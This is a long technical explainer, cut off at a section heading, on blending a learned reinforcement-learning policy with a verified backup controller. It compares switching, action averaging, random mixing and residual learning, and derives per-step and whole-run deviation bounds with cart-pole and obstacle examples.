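# Blending a learned policy with a verified backup controller to limit how far behaviour can deviate

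## Learned policies, backup controllers and what it means to blend them

A controller is a rule for choosing a machine's next action based on its current condition. Engineers can derive the rule from a model of the machine, or a computer can learn it by trial and error. The learned rule often performs better, but usually nobody can prove much about it. The engineered rule tends to be more cautious and is sometimes proven safe. Blending means running both and executing a weighted combination of their outputs, in the hope of keeping much of the learned rule's performance while staying close to behaviour that someone has checked. The technique comes from control engineering and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by acting and collecting rewards.

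### A cart and a pole

A common test problem in both fields is a cart on a track with a pole hinged to its top. The pole falls over unless the controller keeps pushing the cart left and right to balance it. The *state* is the information that describes the system at one moment, here the position and speed of the cart and the angle and angular speed of the pole. The *action* is what the controller does in response, here applying a horizontal force to the cart. A *policy*, which is another word for a controller, maps each state to an action, or to a probability distribution from which the system draws an action.

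A learner also needs a score. *Control Regularization for Reduced Variance Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Verma and colleagues, 2019) gives its cart-pole a reward of −100|θ| − 2x² at each step, where θ is the angle of the pole from the vertical and x is the distance of the cart from the centre. A pole leaning by 0.1 with the cart 0.5 off centre gets −10.5, and an upright pole with the cart at the centre gets 0. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a whole run, with later ones counting for less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where the *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps ahead counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one.

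Reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return. In the policy gradient methods that Cheng and colleagues use, the computer runs the current policy, records the states, actions and rewards, and then shifts the policy's parameters (typically neural network weights) in the direction that raises the estimated return. It then repeats this with the new policy, sometimes for millions of rounds.

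### Why the learned policy has no guarantee

Expected return is an average, so a policy can score very well and still fail from a state that rarely occurs. In *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared eight methods on a simulated cart-pole with safety limits on position and angle. Plain reinforcement learning achieved the highest return but broke the limits an average of 74.4 times per run, while two methods with a backup controller never broke them.

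A policy that learns by trial and error finds out that an action is bad by taking it. That may not matter in a simulator. Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems*, give the example of drug dosing for a new patient, where the controller has to avoid harm from the first dose and data from other patients is only a rough guide.

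Training is also not very repeatable. Cheng and colleagues reproduce the results of 100 training runs on a simulated walking humanoid. The runs differed only in their starting parameters and random seeds, but their rewards varied enormously. Good test results for one policy are therefore weak evidence about the next policy trained by the same procedure.

Checking the finished policy instead may be impractical. The work required depends on what the computer scientist Lui Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, calls logical complexity, which he measures by the number of states to be checked. A complex component can have too many states to verify in practice.

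### What "verified" can mean

The backup controller avoids the problem because it is simple. For the cart-pole, the force it applies can be a fixed weighted sum of the four state numbers. It may be sluggish or hold the cart somewhere useless for the task, but engineers can analyse it. The properties they establish this way vary a good deal from case to case.

The classical result is a proof of stability on a model. Engineers write down equations of motion, simplify them near the upright position, and look for a *Lyapunov function*, an energy-like quantity that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls along every path the system takes under the controller. For example, if a controller halves the distance x to the target at each step, V = x² falls to a quarter of its previous value each time, so the system must approach the target. For the cart-pole, the usual candidate is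 V(s) = sᵀPs, where s is the list of state variables and P is a suitable matrix. The states with V below some level fill an ellipsoid around the balanced position.

Such a proof holds for the model's equations, which may not describe the real cart accurately. The difference between the real system and the model is the *model error*, and it can be large. Cheng and colleagues deliberately based their cart-pole backup controller on a simplified model whose mass and length values were off by about 60%.

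A related guarantee is that the system never leaves a given set of states. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) defines a set as *forward invariant* under a controller if every path that starts in the set stays in it. A Lyapunov function V supplies such sets directly, because if V can only decrease, a state inside the ellipsoid V ≤ c cannot leave it.

This set is usually smaller than the set of permitted states. A pole may be within its permitted angle but falling too fast for any available force to save it. Foo's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a slide summary of Sha's article of the same title, compares this to a car that brakes just before it hits a wall. Engineers therefore look for an invariant set inside the permitted one, and Foo describes how standard optimisation tools find the largest ellipsoid that fits.

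"Verified" has to mean something weaker when no good model exists. Foo mentions chemical plants, for which engineers may have to map the recoverable region by experiment. *RECREG* (2026) goes further and trains the backup policy alongside the task policy. It relies on probabilistic safe sets, which are states from which the backup policy should keep the probability of a violation under a chosen tolerance. These sets are estimated during training, so the assurance depends on the accuracy of the estimates. A long service record is another kind of evidence. The Boeing 777's secondary controller is based on the control laws of the older 747, which Sha considers simple and well understood after more than 25 years of use.

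These guarantees all assume that the backup controller acts alone. If a fifth of the force on the cart comes from the learned policy instead, V may rise where the proof showed it falling, and the system may leave a set that was invariant under the backup controller. Any guarantee for a blend needs an additional argument, with more assumptions about the learned policy or the weight.

### The blend

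Let w be the weight on the backup controller, a number from 0 to 1. The executed action is

w × (backup action) + (1 − w) × (learned action).

If the backup action is 0, the learned action is 1 and w = 0.8, the executed action is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. At this w, the executed action is one fifth of the way from the backup action to the learned one, however far apart they are.

That departure from the backup controller is the *deviation* of the blend, measured here on a single action. One can also measure it on action probabilities, on the states the system passes through, or on returns, and a deviation that is small on one measure can be large on another. For example, small differences in the force applied to an unbalanced pole can grow into large differences in its later states.

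Averaging requires that the in-between actions exist. If the cart accepts any force from −10 to 10, the mean of two permitted forces is also permitted. In the original version of the cart-pole simulator there are only two possible pushes, and there is nothing halfway between them; Cheng and colleagues changed the simulator to accept a continuous force. (A blend can also pick one of the two controllers at random at each step, with probability w for the backup, which works for any set of actions.)

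The weight may be constant or depend on the state. If it only takes the values 0 and 1, the blend is a switch. Cao and colleagues give the usual switching rule, in which the system computes a safety margin for the current state and executes the learned action if the margin is above a threshold, or the backup action otherwise.

A switch passes the learned action through unchanged whenever w = 0, however extreme it is, so safety depends on handing over to the backup controller in time. Blending with a constant w = 0.8 needs no monitor and reduces every deviation from the backup action to a fifth of its original size. But the backup controller then never has full control, so its own proof never directly applies. A weight that varies with the state and reaches 1 near the edge of a safe set aims to combine some of the benefits of both approaches.

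Some methods combine a backup and a learned controller without blending them in this sense. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection* (2025) keeps a certified backup controller frozen and adds the output of a neural network, which is zero when training starts. No weight in the sum caps the network's output, so the training procedure has to limit it.

### From switching to blending

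Switching between controllers came before blending them. Sha's 2001 article describes a switching design that engineers know as the Simplex architecture. His later account explains the idea with a sorting program. Suppose programmers have proved that a slow routine, bubble sort, always sorts correctly, and also have a fast routine that they cannot verify. They run the fast one, but allow it only to rearrange the items, never to change, add or delete any. A verified check then goes through the output once to see whether it is in order. If the check fails, or a timer runs out first, bubble sort sorts the items instead, so the whole program is provably correct no matter what the fast routine contains.

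There may be no way to tell whether a command to a moving machine is correct. In Sha's approach, the system may therefore execute a command of unknown quality if the resulting state is still within the simple controller's stability margin, and rejects it otherwise. On the Boeing 777, which follows the same principle, the more sophisticated normal controller should keep the aircraft inside the region that the secondary controller can stabilise.

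Foo's summary divides the system into a high-assurance subsystem and a high-performance subsystem, and already lists neural networks among the hard-to-verify parts that the high-performance subsystem may contain. Control switches between the two at the boundary of the Lyapunov ellipsoid. Sha's group demonstrated this with Telelab, a physical inverted pendulum that people could control over the web. Visitors could upload new control software while the pendulum was running, and even if the software had bugs, the system would take back control before the pendulum fell.

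Simplex is still in use, now often around neural networks. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) pairs a monitor with a simpler controller and tests them on a rotary pendulum and a small rover. Much of the research concerns where to put the switching line, because an overcautious line takes the better controller out of use when it could still run safely. *Real time reachability for verified simplex design* added calculations during operation to the ones made beforehand, which made the usable region for an inverted pendulum 227% larger than with an earlier approach. Adhikary and Dey (2026) object in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* that existing backup designs set no deadline for bringing the system back on course.

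Mixing originated separately in adaptive control, which deals with machines that have an unknown physical constant. Engineers design several controllers in advance, each suited to part of the range in which the constant may lie, and a supervisor chooses among them as data comes in. Kuipers and Ioannou (2010), in *Multiple Model Adaptive Control With Mixing*, trace these methods to the 1970s and describe two problems with switching near the border between two ranges. A supervisor that is slow to switch can get stuck with the worse controller, while a quick one may keep flipping between the two and disturb the machine each time. Kuipers and Ioannou let the ranges overlap and fade from one controller to the next across the overlap. In their introductory example, every weighted mean of the two controllers meets the design goal in the overlap, because each controller does so alone.

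This last condition fails once one of the controllers is a learned policy. Cheng and colleagues made that step in 2019, citing Kuipers and Ioannou as the inspiration for a weight that follows confidence in the learned controller. They describe the blend as *regularization*, a penalty for straying from the backup controller. For a single number, the averaged action is the a that minimises

(a − learned action)² + λ(a − backup action)².

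With a learned action of 1, a backup action of 0 and λ = 4, the expression is (a − 1)² + 4a², which is smallest at a = 0.2. This is the same blend as w = 0.8, and λ = 4 is also roughly the setting that gave the best learning results on the paper's cart-pole.

Later work mostly lets the weight vary. Tian and colleagues learn it separately for each state, and Cao and colleagues tie it to the safety margin. Singletary and colleagues did the latter on an F-16 in flight, with a human pilot in the place of the learned policy. Their symbols differ:

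| Source | Symbol and range | Backup weight w |
|---|---|---|
| Sha (Simplex) | none, a switching rule | 0 or 1 |
| Cheng and colleagues | λ, from 0 upwards | λ/(1 + λ) |
| Tian and colleagues | β, from 0 to 1 | β |
| Cao and colleagues | λ, from 0 to 1 | λ |
| Singletary and colleagues | λ, from 0 to 1 | λ |

λ is easy to misread because its definition varies between papers. Cheng and colleagues use λ = 1 to mean an even split between the two controllers, whereas Cao and colleagues and Singletary and colleagues use it to mean that the backup controller has taken over completely.

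## Averaging two actions and choosing at random between two controllers

Suppose the backup controller proposes action u in the current state and the learned policy proposes v. Action averaging executes a = wu + (1 − w)v. Random mixing executes u with probability w and v otherwise, with a new draw at every step. Both methods have the same expected action in that state, but they limit different things and fail in different situations.

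### The bound on an averaged action

Subtracting u from both sides of the averaging formula gives

a − u = (1 − w)(v − u).

So the executed action is exactly (1 − w) times as far from the backup action as the learned action is. This follows from arithmetic alone, without a model of the machine, and holds for a single force or for the four thrusts of a drone.

However, a fixed weight limits the deviation as a proportion of the gap between the two proposals, but doesn't limit its size. If a cart-pole's backup controller proposes a force of −5 and w = 0.8, a learned output of 45 gives 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 45 = 5, a force of the same size in the opposite direction. In general, for any weight below 1, the learned policy can produce any executed action c by outputting v = (c − wu)/(1 − w). The deviation is bounded only if the two proposals are never more than some distance D apart, in which case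 it is at most (1 − w)D.

Ordinary training can produce outputs like this. Cao and colleagues, for example, train the learned policy on the estimated return of the executed action, not of the policy's proposal. If the weight were fixed at 0.8 and the most rewarding force were 5, this training would push the proposal towards 45.

The theoretical results on averaging therefore assume a limit. Cheng and colleagues' stability theorem requires the two actions to differ by at most a constant, and their cart accepts only forces from −10 to 10. If the software clips the learned force to that range before averaging, the executed force in the example lies between −6 and −2, which pushes the cart left whatever the network outputs. Clipping only the average is not enough, because a learned output of 70 would give −4 + 14 = 10, which is within the range but is full force in the wrong direction.

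Averaging two permitted actions always gives another permitted action if the set of permitted actions is *convex*, meaning that the straight line between any two actions in the set stays inside it. Tian and colleagues assume separate upper and lower limits on each component of the action, which make the set convex. The original cart-pole task permits only two fixed pushes, so its set of actions is not convex.

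### The bound on random mixing

For random mixing, the natural thing to compare is probabilities. Let E be any event concerning the executed action, such as "the force exceeds 8". If E has probability p under the backup controller and q under the learned policy, its probability under the mixture is wp + (1 − w)q. The difference from the backup controller is

wp + (1 − w)q − p = (1 − w)(q − p).

Since p and q both lie between 0 and 1, this difference is at most 1 − w in size. The largest difference over all events is the *total variation distance*, so the total variation distance between the mixture and the backup controller is at most 1 − w.

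This bound holds however large the learned action is. When w = 0.8, even an output of 45 million is executed with probability at most 0.2. The bound doesn't require a convex set either, because the system only executes actions that one of the two controllers proposed.

Random mixing, however, limits only how often the system departs from the backup controller, not how badly. If the backup controller never takes a disastrous action in some state, the mixture takes one there with probability at most 1 − w, where w is the probability of choosing the backup controller. At w = 0.8 that is up to 20% for a single step, and the physical cart-pole of Cao and colleagues runs at 50 steps a second. With an untrusted policy, w therefore has to be very close to 1 to give much protection even on a single step, and the risk accumulates over a run.

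Mixing is convenient when engineers want to do calculations on the blend in advance. *Synthesis of Shared Control Protocols with Provable Safety and Performance Guarantees* (2016) does this for a robot that shares control with a person. It models the robot's possible behaviour as a Markov decision process, which lists the states, the actions and the probabilities of moving between states. It treats the person's commands as one sample from a strategy and blends that strategy with the robot's own. The blended strategy must meet a safety and performance specification while departing as little as possible from the human strategy, and the paper formulates this as a linear optimisation problem.

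### Small in one measure, large in the other

Neither bound implies the other. Suppose the backup force is 0, the learned force is 0.005 and w = 0.8. Averaging executes a force of 0.001, which makes no practical difference to the cart. Yet the total variation distance from the backup controller is 1, the largest possible value, because the backup force is always exactly 0 and the averaged force never is.

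The reverse happens with random mixing when w = 0.99 and the learned force is 1,000. The total variation distance is only 0.01, but the force is wrong by 1,000 about once in a hundred steps.

Random noise in the actions reduces the contrast. If two controllers add Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation σ to forces that differ by d, the total variation distance between their action distributions is 2Φ(d/(2σ)) − 1, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For d = 0.2, this is about 0.08 when σ = 1 and practically 1 when σ = 0.01. So when actions are averaged, the total variation distance depends as much on the noise as on the change in the action.

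Cheng and colleagues define their blend by averaging actions, but they compute its total variation distance from the backup controller by averaging probabilities. This gives a factor of 1/(1 + λ), or 1 − w, which is correct for random mixing. In their setting, the backup controller is deterministic and the learned policy is Gaussian, so the averaged action almost never equals the backup action, and the true distance is 1 for every w below 1. Their bound on bias relies on the same substitution.

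### An obstacle ahead

Suppose a vehicle is approaching an obstacle that blocks every heading less than 20° from straight ahead. The backup controller steers 30° left and the learned policy steers 30° right, and either action would clear the obstacle. Averaging the two with w = 0.5 steers the vehicle straight ahead, into the obstacle.

A larger weight on the backup does not necessarily help. At w = 0.8 the average heading is 18° to the left, which still causes a collision. The averaging bound holds, since the two proposals are 60° apart and the executed heading is 12° from the backup heading, exactly a fifth of that distance. But staying close to a safe action prevents a collision only if there is enough room around that action. The backup heading clears the obstacle by 10°, so the average is safe only if (1 − w) × 60° is at most 10°, which requires a w of at least 5/6.

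All the steering angles in this example are within the vehicle's limits, and those limits form a convex set. The safe angles do not form a convex set, because they consist of two ranges with a gap between them. A convex set of permitted actions ensures only that the machine can carry out the average, not that the average is safe.

The problem also arises in shared control, where a person and a machine steer together. The machine typically averages the person's command with its own. *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (Trautman, 2015) describes this approach as widely adopted for assistive wheelchairs and points out that the weighted average of two safe trajectories can be unsafe.

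Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020), in *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, found the same failure by experiment. They used an algorithm to search simulated layouts and joystick inputs for cases in which a robot arm under shared control would fail. When the user and the robot were heading for opposite sides of an obstacle, the averaged commands drove the arm into it, even when the simulated user was nearly perfect and each trajectory was collision-free by itself. They then reproduced some of the scenarios on a real arm and joystick.

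*Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models* (Soh and Lim, 2026) suggests that a cleverer formula than the straight average would not avoid the gap either. Soh and Lim study robot policies that turn random noise into actions through a continuous function. In one of their examples, a robot has to pass a kitchen island on the left or the right. They prove that if such a policy can produce safe actions of both kinds, with forbidden ones in between, it must also produce forbidden ones with some positive probability, and that more data or better training does not remove the problem.

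The same reasoning applies to blending. As w goes from 0 to 1, the executed action moves continuously from the learned proposal to the backup proposal, so at some weights it must be in the gap. This is true of every continuous path between the two, not just the straight one. Soh and Lim suggest making a discrete choice between left and right before working out the details of the movement.

Random mixing does make a discrete choice, and at each step the vehicle steers 30° one way or the other. Unfortunately it makes the choice again at the next step. If the proposals stay the same and there are many draws before the vehicle reaches the obstacle, the sideways movements partly cancel. At w = 0.8 the vehicle zigzags along an average course of about 19° to the left, and probably hits the obstacle after all. (A good learned policy would presumably change its mind once the vehicle was far enough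 to the left, but the bound does not depend on the policy being good and cannot promise this.)

*IMLE Policy* (2025) describes the same oscillation in a single learned policy that samples afresh at each step. To counter it, the method generates a batch of candidate trajectories and executes the one closest to the unfinished part of the previous trajectory. With two controllers, a simple equivalent is to choose one at random and keep it until the vehicle has passed the obstacle. The bound of 1 − w then applies to the whole manoeuvre, because there is only one draw. However, if the learned policy is chosen, the backup controller has no influence until the manoeuvre is over.

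Another option is to keep the average and check the result. *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) blends the human and robot commands, then enforces safety when the software converts the desired arm motion into joint movements. This can handle the obstacle, but the safety comes from the check rather than the blending weight, and the check requires the obstacle's location.

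### Averaging as regularization

The penalty form of averaging, given earlier for a single number, also holds when an action has several components. The quantity to minimise is then

‖a − v‖² + λ‖a − u‖².

At the minimum the gradient is zero, so 2(a − v) + 2λ(a − u) = 0, and therefore

a = (v + λu)/(1 + λ).

With w = λ/(1 + λ), this is the averaging formula. Lemma 1 of Cheng and colleagues is the version for a learned policy that draws its actions from a Gaussian distribution. In this version, the *mean* executed action minimises the expression above, with v now the mean learned action. They scale distances by the covariance Σ of the exploration noise, so a departure counts for more in directions with little noise, but the solution does not change because both terms are scaled in the same way. Tian and colleagues extend the lemma to a weight that varies with the state, where the penalty is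 λ = w/(1 − w). The penalty is 99 at w = 0.99 and grows without limit as w approaches 1.

The lemma covers only the mean. Cao and colleagues give the whole distribution of the executed action, which is Gaussian with covariance (1 − w)²Σ if the backup action is fixed and the weight depends only on the state. At w = 0.8 the exploration noise has a fifth of its original standard deviation, so averaging makes the system behave more like the backup controller and less erratically. Cheng and colleagues' proof leaves the covariance at Σ and in one place gives the backup action the wrong weight, 1/(1 + λ). Neither error affects the result for the mean, as the derivation above confirms.

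Trautman derives the average from probability theory by placing a Gaussian distribution around each proposal and multiplying the two. The most probable action is then a weighted mean in which each proposal's weight is inversely proportional to its variance. For example, if the learned proposal has four times the variance of the backup proposal, w, the weight on the backup, is 0.8. The weight can therefore be interpreted as relative confidence. But the derivation also assumes that each controller has a single best action and that other actions are worse the further they are from it. This helps to explain the failure near an obstacle, where going left or right may both be good and going down the middle terrible. Trautman's alternative keeps all of the planner's options open until the planner has been combined with the model of the user.

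Cheng and colleagues also state the problem with a constraint in place of the penalty: find the action closest to the learned one among those within a fixed distance of the backup action. In any single state the two versions agree for a suitable choice of distance. They do not agree across states, because a fixed λ allows a larger deviation wherever the controllers disagree more. The paper writes the permitted distance as a function of λ alone, which cannot be right in general. The following comparison uses a weight of 0.8 and a distance limit of 2:

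| Distance between the proposals | Deviation at w = 0.8 | Deviation with a limit of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 40 | 8 | 2 |

The fixed limit leaves small disagreements unchanged and reduces large ones to the limit, so it bounds the deviation absolutely, which a fixed weight does not. A fixed weight also holds back small improvements that are probably harmless. Ratio caps apply a similar limit to action probabilities.

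Cheng and colleagues trained a policy on the cart-pole with the penalty but without blending. It earned a lower reward than blending did, and the results still varied a great deal between runs. The two methods have the same ideal solution, but training evidently need not find it.

### Residual learning

*Residual learning* leaves the backup action at full strength and adds a learned correction r:

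a = u + r.

An averaged action can always be written in this form, with r = (1 − w)(v − u), but the methods differ in what the network has to produce. When the network outputs zero, averaging executes wu, which at w = 0.8 omits a fifth of the backup force, while residual learning executes u itself. This is useful before the network has learned anything, and it is why *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection* can start with an unmodified certified controller.

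If the correction can never be larger than c, the executed action is always within c of the backup action. Many residual methods do not impose such a limit, and a small scaling factor does not guarantee one. *Residual MPC* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2025) trains a correction for a 25-kilogram humanoid robot whose base controller uses model predictive control, which repeatedly plans a short way ahead with a model of the robot. The method multiplies the learned torques by 0.1 before adding them. The base action therefore has weight 1 and the correction has weight 0.1, so the weights do not sum to 1 as they would in a blend.

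In simulation, the correction widened the range of forward speeds that the robot could follow by about 78% and let it cross uneven ground where it fell with the base controller alone. Around the times when a foot was about to touch down or lift off, the learned torques almost directly opposed the base torques. The benefit came partly from overruling the base controller, which is a problem if the guarantee depends on that controller.

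Opposing commands can also stop a machine. In another of Fontaine and Nikolaidis's scenarios, one bottle stood close behind another and the simulated user wanted the far one. The software added the user's velocity command to the robot's own command towards the near bottle. The two cancelled and the arm stayed where it was, although a user could have freed it by pushing the joystick all the way.

The correction can also be limited to states where the base policy is uncertain, as Dodeja, Schmeckpeper and colleagues (2025) do in *Accelerating Residual Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*. They measure uncertainty by the distance to the nearest training example or by the disagreement among several copies of the policy. The uncertainty threshold falls to zero during training, so the correction eventually applies everywhere. They compare their method with an earlier one, Policy Decorator,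 which limits the size of the correction and chooses at random whether to apply it, and so bounds both the size and the probability of a departure at each step. However, the base policies in these experiments are learned from demonstrations, so staying close to them does not prove that the behaviour is safe.

*Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection* adds a learned correction to the action of a certified backup controller and gives conditions for the combined system to remain stable. In every state of the certified region, the combined action must be permitted, the next state must still be in the region, and the Lyapunov function must fall by at least a fixed fraction of the decrease proved for the backup controller. The method adjusts each training update to meet these conditions and switches the correction off close to the target, where the backup controller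 acts alone. In practice, the software tests the conditions only on a selected set of dangerous scenarios, not on every state, so the assurance depends on how well those scenarios are chosen.

Cao and colleagues compared residual learning with averaging under a learned weight, the approach of Tian and colleagues. These are the average numbers of safety violations over five training runs:

| Task | Residual learning | Averaging with a learned weight |
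|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 16.4 | 39.8 |
| Blood glucose control | 47.8 | 0 |
| Quadrotor drone | 1,258.8 | 47,149.6 |
| Four-legged robot | 522.6 | 960.6 |

Residual learning did better on three of the four tasks, but neither method was reliably safe, even though both had a backup controller. Cao and colleagues attribute averaging's violations to how the weight is set. Training adjusts the weight for task performance alone, and violations rose sharply as the weight fell. The cart-pole mean of 39.8 violations comes entirely from one run. The paper reports a standard deviation of 89.0, which is only possible with that mean over five runs if one run had 199 violations and the other four had none.

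## From deviation at one step to deviation over a whole run

A controller that runs at 50 steps a second takes 500 steps in ten seconds, and each step starts from wherever the last one left the system. A small deviation can therefore recur many times, and each occurrence can affect every later step. How fast the total deviation grows depends mainly on whether the backup controller can undo earlier deviations.

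### The chance of ever leaving the backup controller

Under random mixing, the backup controller acts on all T steps of a run with probability w^T, so the learned policy acts at least once with probability

1 − w^T.

For w = 0.99, a learned share (1 − w) of one per cent, and T = 500, or ten seconds, the probability that the learned policy acts at least once is about 0.993. Keeping this probability under 5% requires a learned share of about 1 in 10,000 for a ten-second run and about 3 in ten million for an hour-long run.

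The same number, 1 − w^T, limits how much the blend can change the probability of any event in the run, such as the pole falling. With probability w^T, every draw goes to the backup controller, and the run is then distributed as if the backup controller had acted alone. The distribution over whole runs is therefore a mixture that gives the backup controller's distribution weight w^T, so its total variation distance from that distribution is at most 1 − w^T. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) uses this argument to analyse programs that learn to copy an expert. It gives the expert, rather than the learned policy, a small share and simplifies the bound to the number of steps times that share. Here the simplified bound is T(1 − w), which gives no useful limit once the learned policy's share reaches 1/T.

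The bound counts every learned action as a departure, including harmless ones, but rare bad actions can matter in practice. Ross and colleagues tested several methods on a racing game in which a kart steers five times a second along a track floating in space. One method, SMILe, picks at random among several learned policies at each step. After 20 rounds of training, its kart still fell off about twice a lap, or on about 0.2% of steps, since a lap takes about 1,000. They think this was partly because the random choice sometimes produced a bad action. Their own method trains a single deterministic policy, and its kart never fell off after 15 rounds.

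### The largest possible change in return

Suppose every reward lies between 0 and 1. Until the learned policy first acts, the blended run earns the same rewards as a run of the backup controller, and after that the two can differ by at most 1 per step. Counting steps from 0, the learned policy has acted by step t with probability 1 − w^(t+1). With the discount factor γ, the expected returns therefore differ by at most

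Σ γ^t (1 − w^(t+1)) = 1/(1 − γ) − w/(1 − γw) = (1 − w)/((1 − γ)(1 − γw)).

At γ = 0.99 the largest possible return is 100, and the bound gives:

| Backup weight w | Chance that the learned policy acts within 500 steps | Largest change in return, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | practically 1 | 96 |
| 0.99 | 0.993 | 50 |
| 0.999 | 0.39 | 9.1 |
| 0.9999 | 0.049 | 1.0 |

The discount factor sets the effective length of the run. At γ = 0.99, that length is about 100 steps, so the bound is useful only if the learned policy's share is well below 1/100.

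The bound cannot be improved without further assumptions. For example, if a machine earns a reward of 1 per step under the backup controller, but a single learned action would permanently break it, the expected loss exactly equals the bound.

For such a machine an early departure is worse than a late one. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this point about language models, where each action is the choice of the next token (a word or part of a word) and all later choices depend on it. In its bound, a deviation at step t of T counts in proportion to the T − t steps that remain. The training method based on this bound allows less deviation early on and also limits the running total. To see the size of the effect, suppose that the breakable machine runs for 500 steps with a 5% chance of a learned action in total. If the risk is spread evenly over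 the run, the expected loss is about 12.5 out of 500. If it falls entirely within the last 100 steps, the loss is about 2.5. (The system then gets any benefit of the learned policy only at the end, too.)

### When the backup controller can recover

Most machines survive a single bad action, so the important quantity is how much one learned action lowers the expected return if the backup controller handles everything afterwards. The *advantage* A(s, a) measures this as the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the backup controller, minus the expected return from following the backup controller from s onwards. It is negative when the action lowers the expected return.

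Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, show how these one-step effects add up. Their result, the *performance difference lemma*, holds for any two policies. Here it reads

V(blend) − V(backup) = (1/(1 − γ)) × average of A(s, a),

where V is the expected return and the average runs over the states and actions of the *blended* system, with step t counting in proportion to γ^t.

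The proof is short. Let V(s) be the backup controller's expected return from state s. The return of a blended run is the sum of γ^t r_t, and adding and subtracting V at every step turns it into

V(s₀) + Σ γ^t (r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)).

The expected value of each bracket is the advantage of the action at step t. Nothing in this is approximate.

Under random mixing, the backup controller's own actions have an average advantage of zero in every state, so only the learned share contributes. Let ε be the largest size, over all states, of the learned policy's average advantage. The return then changes by at most

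(1 − w)ε/(1 − γ).

At w = γ = 0.99, this bound equals ε. If the backup controller recovers so well that a learned action changes the return by at most 2, the bound is 2, whereas the previous formula gives 50. If one action can lower the return by the full 100, the previous formula gives the tighter bound.

Ross and colleagues have a similar result for runs of T steps without discounting. Applied to random mixing, it bounds the extra cost by T(1 − w)c, where T(1 − w) is the expected number of learned actions and c is the most that one of them can add to the total cost. With T = 500, w = 0.99 and c = 2, the bound is 5 × 2 = 10. In the worst case c is as large as T, so the bound grows with T². But c does not grow with T if the expert, after a mistake, soon returns to the states it would have visited anyway.

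### Conservative policy iteration

The lemma has a practical drawback, which is that it averages over the states that the blend visits, and nobody knows these before running it. Kakade and Langford therefore prove a bound for random mixing that uses the states the *backup* controller visits. If Ā is the learned policy's average advantage over those states, then

V(blend) − V(backup) ≥ ((1 − w)/(1 − γ)) × (Ā − 2(1 − w)γε/(1 − γw)).

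The term with Ā is the change one would predict from the backup controller's own runs. The other term is a penalty for the fact that the blend ends up in different states. With probability w^t the learned policy has not acted before step t, and the states still follow the backup controller's distribution. Otherwise the average advantage can be off by up to 2ε. Summing over time gives the penalty. The published theorem is only a lower bound, but the same steps also give an upper bound, with the penalty added instead of subtracted. (Kakade and Langford multiply all returns by 1 − γ, which leaves the formula unchanged.)

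When multiplied out, the penalty contains the square of the learned share, so it shrinks quickly as that share falls. With γ = 0.99 and w = 0.999, the return can fall by at most 0.018ε if the learned policy does as well on average as the backup controller in the states that controller usually visits (Ā = 0). Even if a learned action could lower the return by the full 100 in some rare state, the loss would be at most 1.8, compared with 9.1 in the table.

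So the bound is much tighter when the learned policy does well in the states the backup controller normally visits and the learned share, 1 − w, is well below 1 − γ. It is not much use for larger learned shares, because once 1 − w exceeds (1 − γ)/γ, about 0.0101 here, the penalty is larger than the simple bound (1 − w)ε/(1 − γ).

Kakade and Langford wanted the bound for a learning method called *conservative policy iteration*. The method finds a policy with a positive Ā, mixes in a little of it, and starts again from the mixture. If rewards lie between 0 and R and returns are on Kakade and Langford's scale, giving the new policy a share of (1 − γ)Ā/(4R) guarantees an improvement of at least Ā²/(8R). For R = 1, γ = 0.99 and Ā = 0.1, the share is 0.00025 and the guaranteed gain is 0.00125 on a scale from 0 to 1, so progress can be very slow. Each round also dilutes the original policy further,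 so a method like this eventually stops staying close to a verified backup controller.

Many later methods are based on the same idea. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) credits Kakade and Langford with the observation that a new policy's risk is at most the reference policy's risk plus a penalty for the divergence between the two.

In *Reliable Critics*, Eshwar, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) object that guarantees of this kind assume accurate value estimates for every combination of state and action, which are not available in realistic problems. This seems to overstate the requirements of the original method, which only estimates the single number Ā by sampling. However, the sampling requires restarting the system many times from a chosen distribution of states and trying random actions there, which is acceptable in a simulator but not with a patient.

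Another version covers policies that differ from the reference in any way, not just by random mixing. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) restates it with a penalty of 2γξδ²/(1 − γ)², where δ is the largest total variation distance in any state and ξ is the largest absolute advantage. The paper treats language models without discounting, so the number of tokens T replaces 1/(1 − γ) and the penalty grows roughly with T².

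This growth can make the bound useless. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with 4,096 tokens and a Kullback–Leibler divergence (another measure of how far apart two distributions are) of at most 0.0001 per token. The classical bound on the error of the predicted change is 1,677, although the reward is never more than 1. Their own bounds reduce this to 8.2, or to 4.1 with more information about the total variation distances, but even 4.1 is too large to be informative.

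Qi and colleagues also give a bound that depends on the average distance along the reference policy's own runs and grows only in proportion to T. But this average can be small even if the policies differ completely in a rare state. Li and colleagues prove that limiting the average divergence, however tightly, does not limit the largest divergence.

### A bound that uses the weight in only one state

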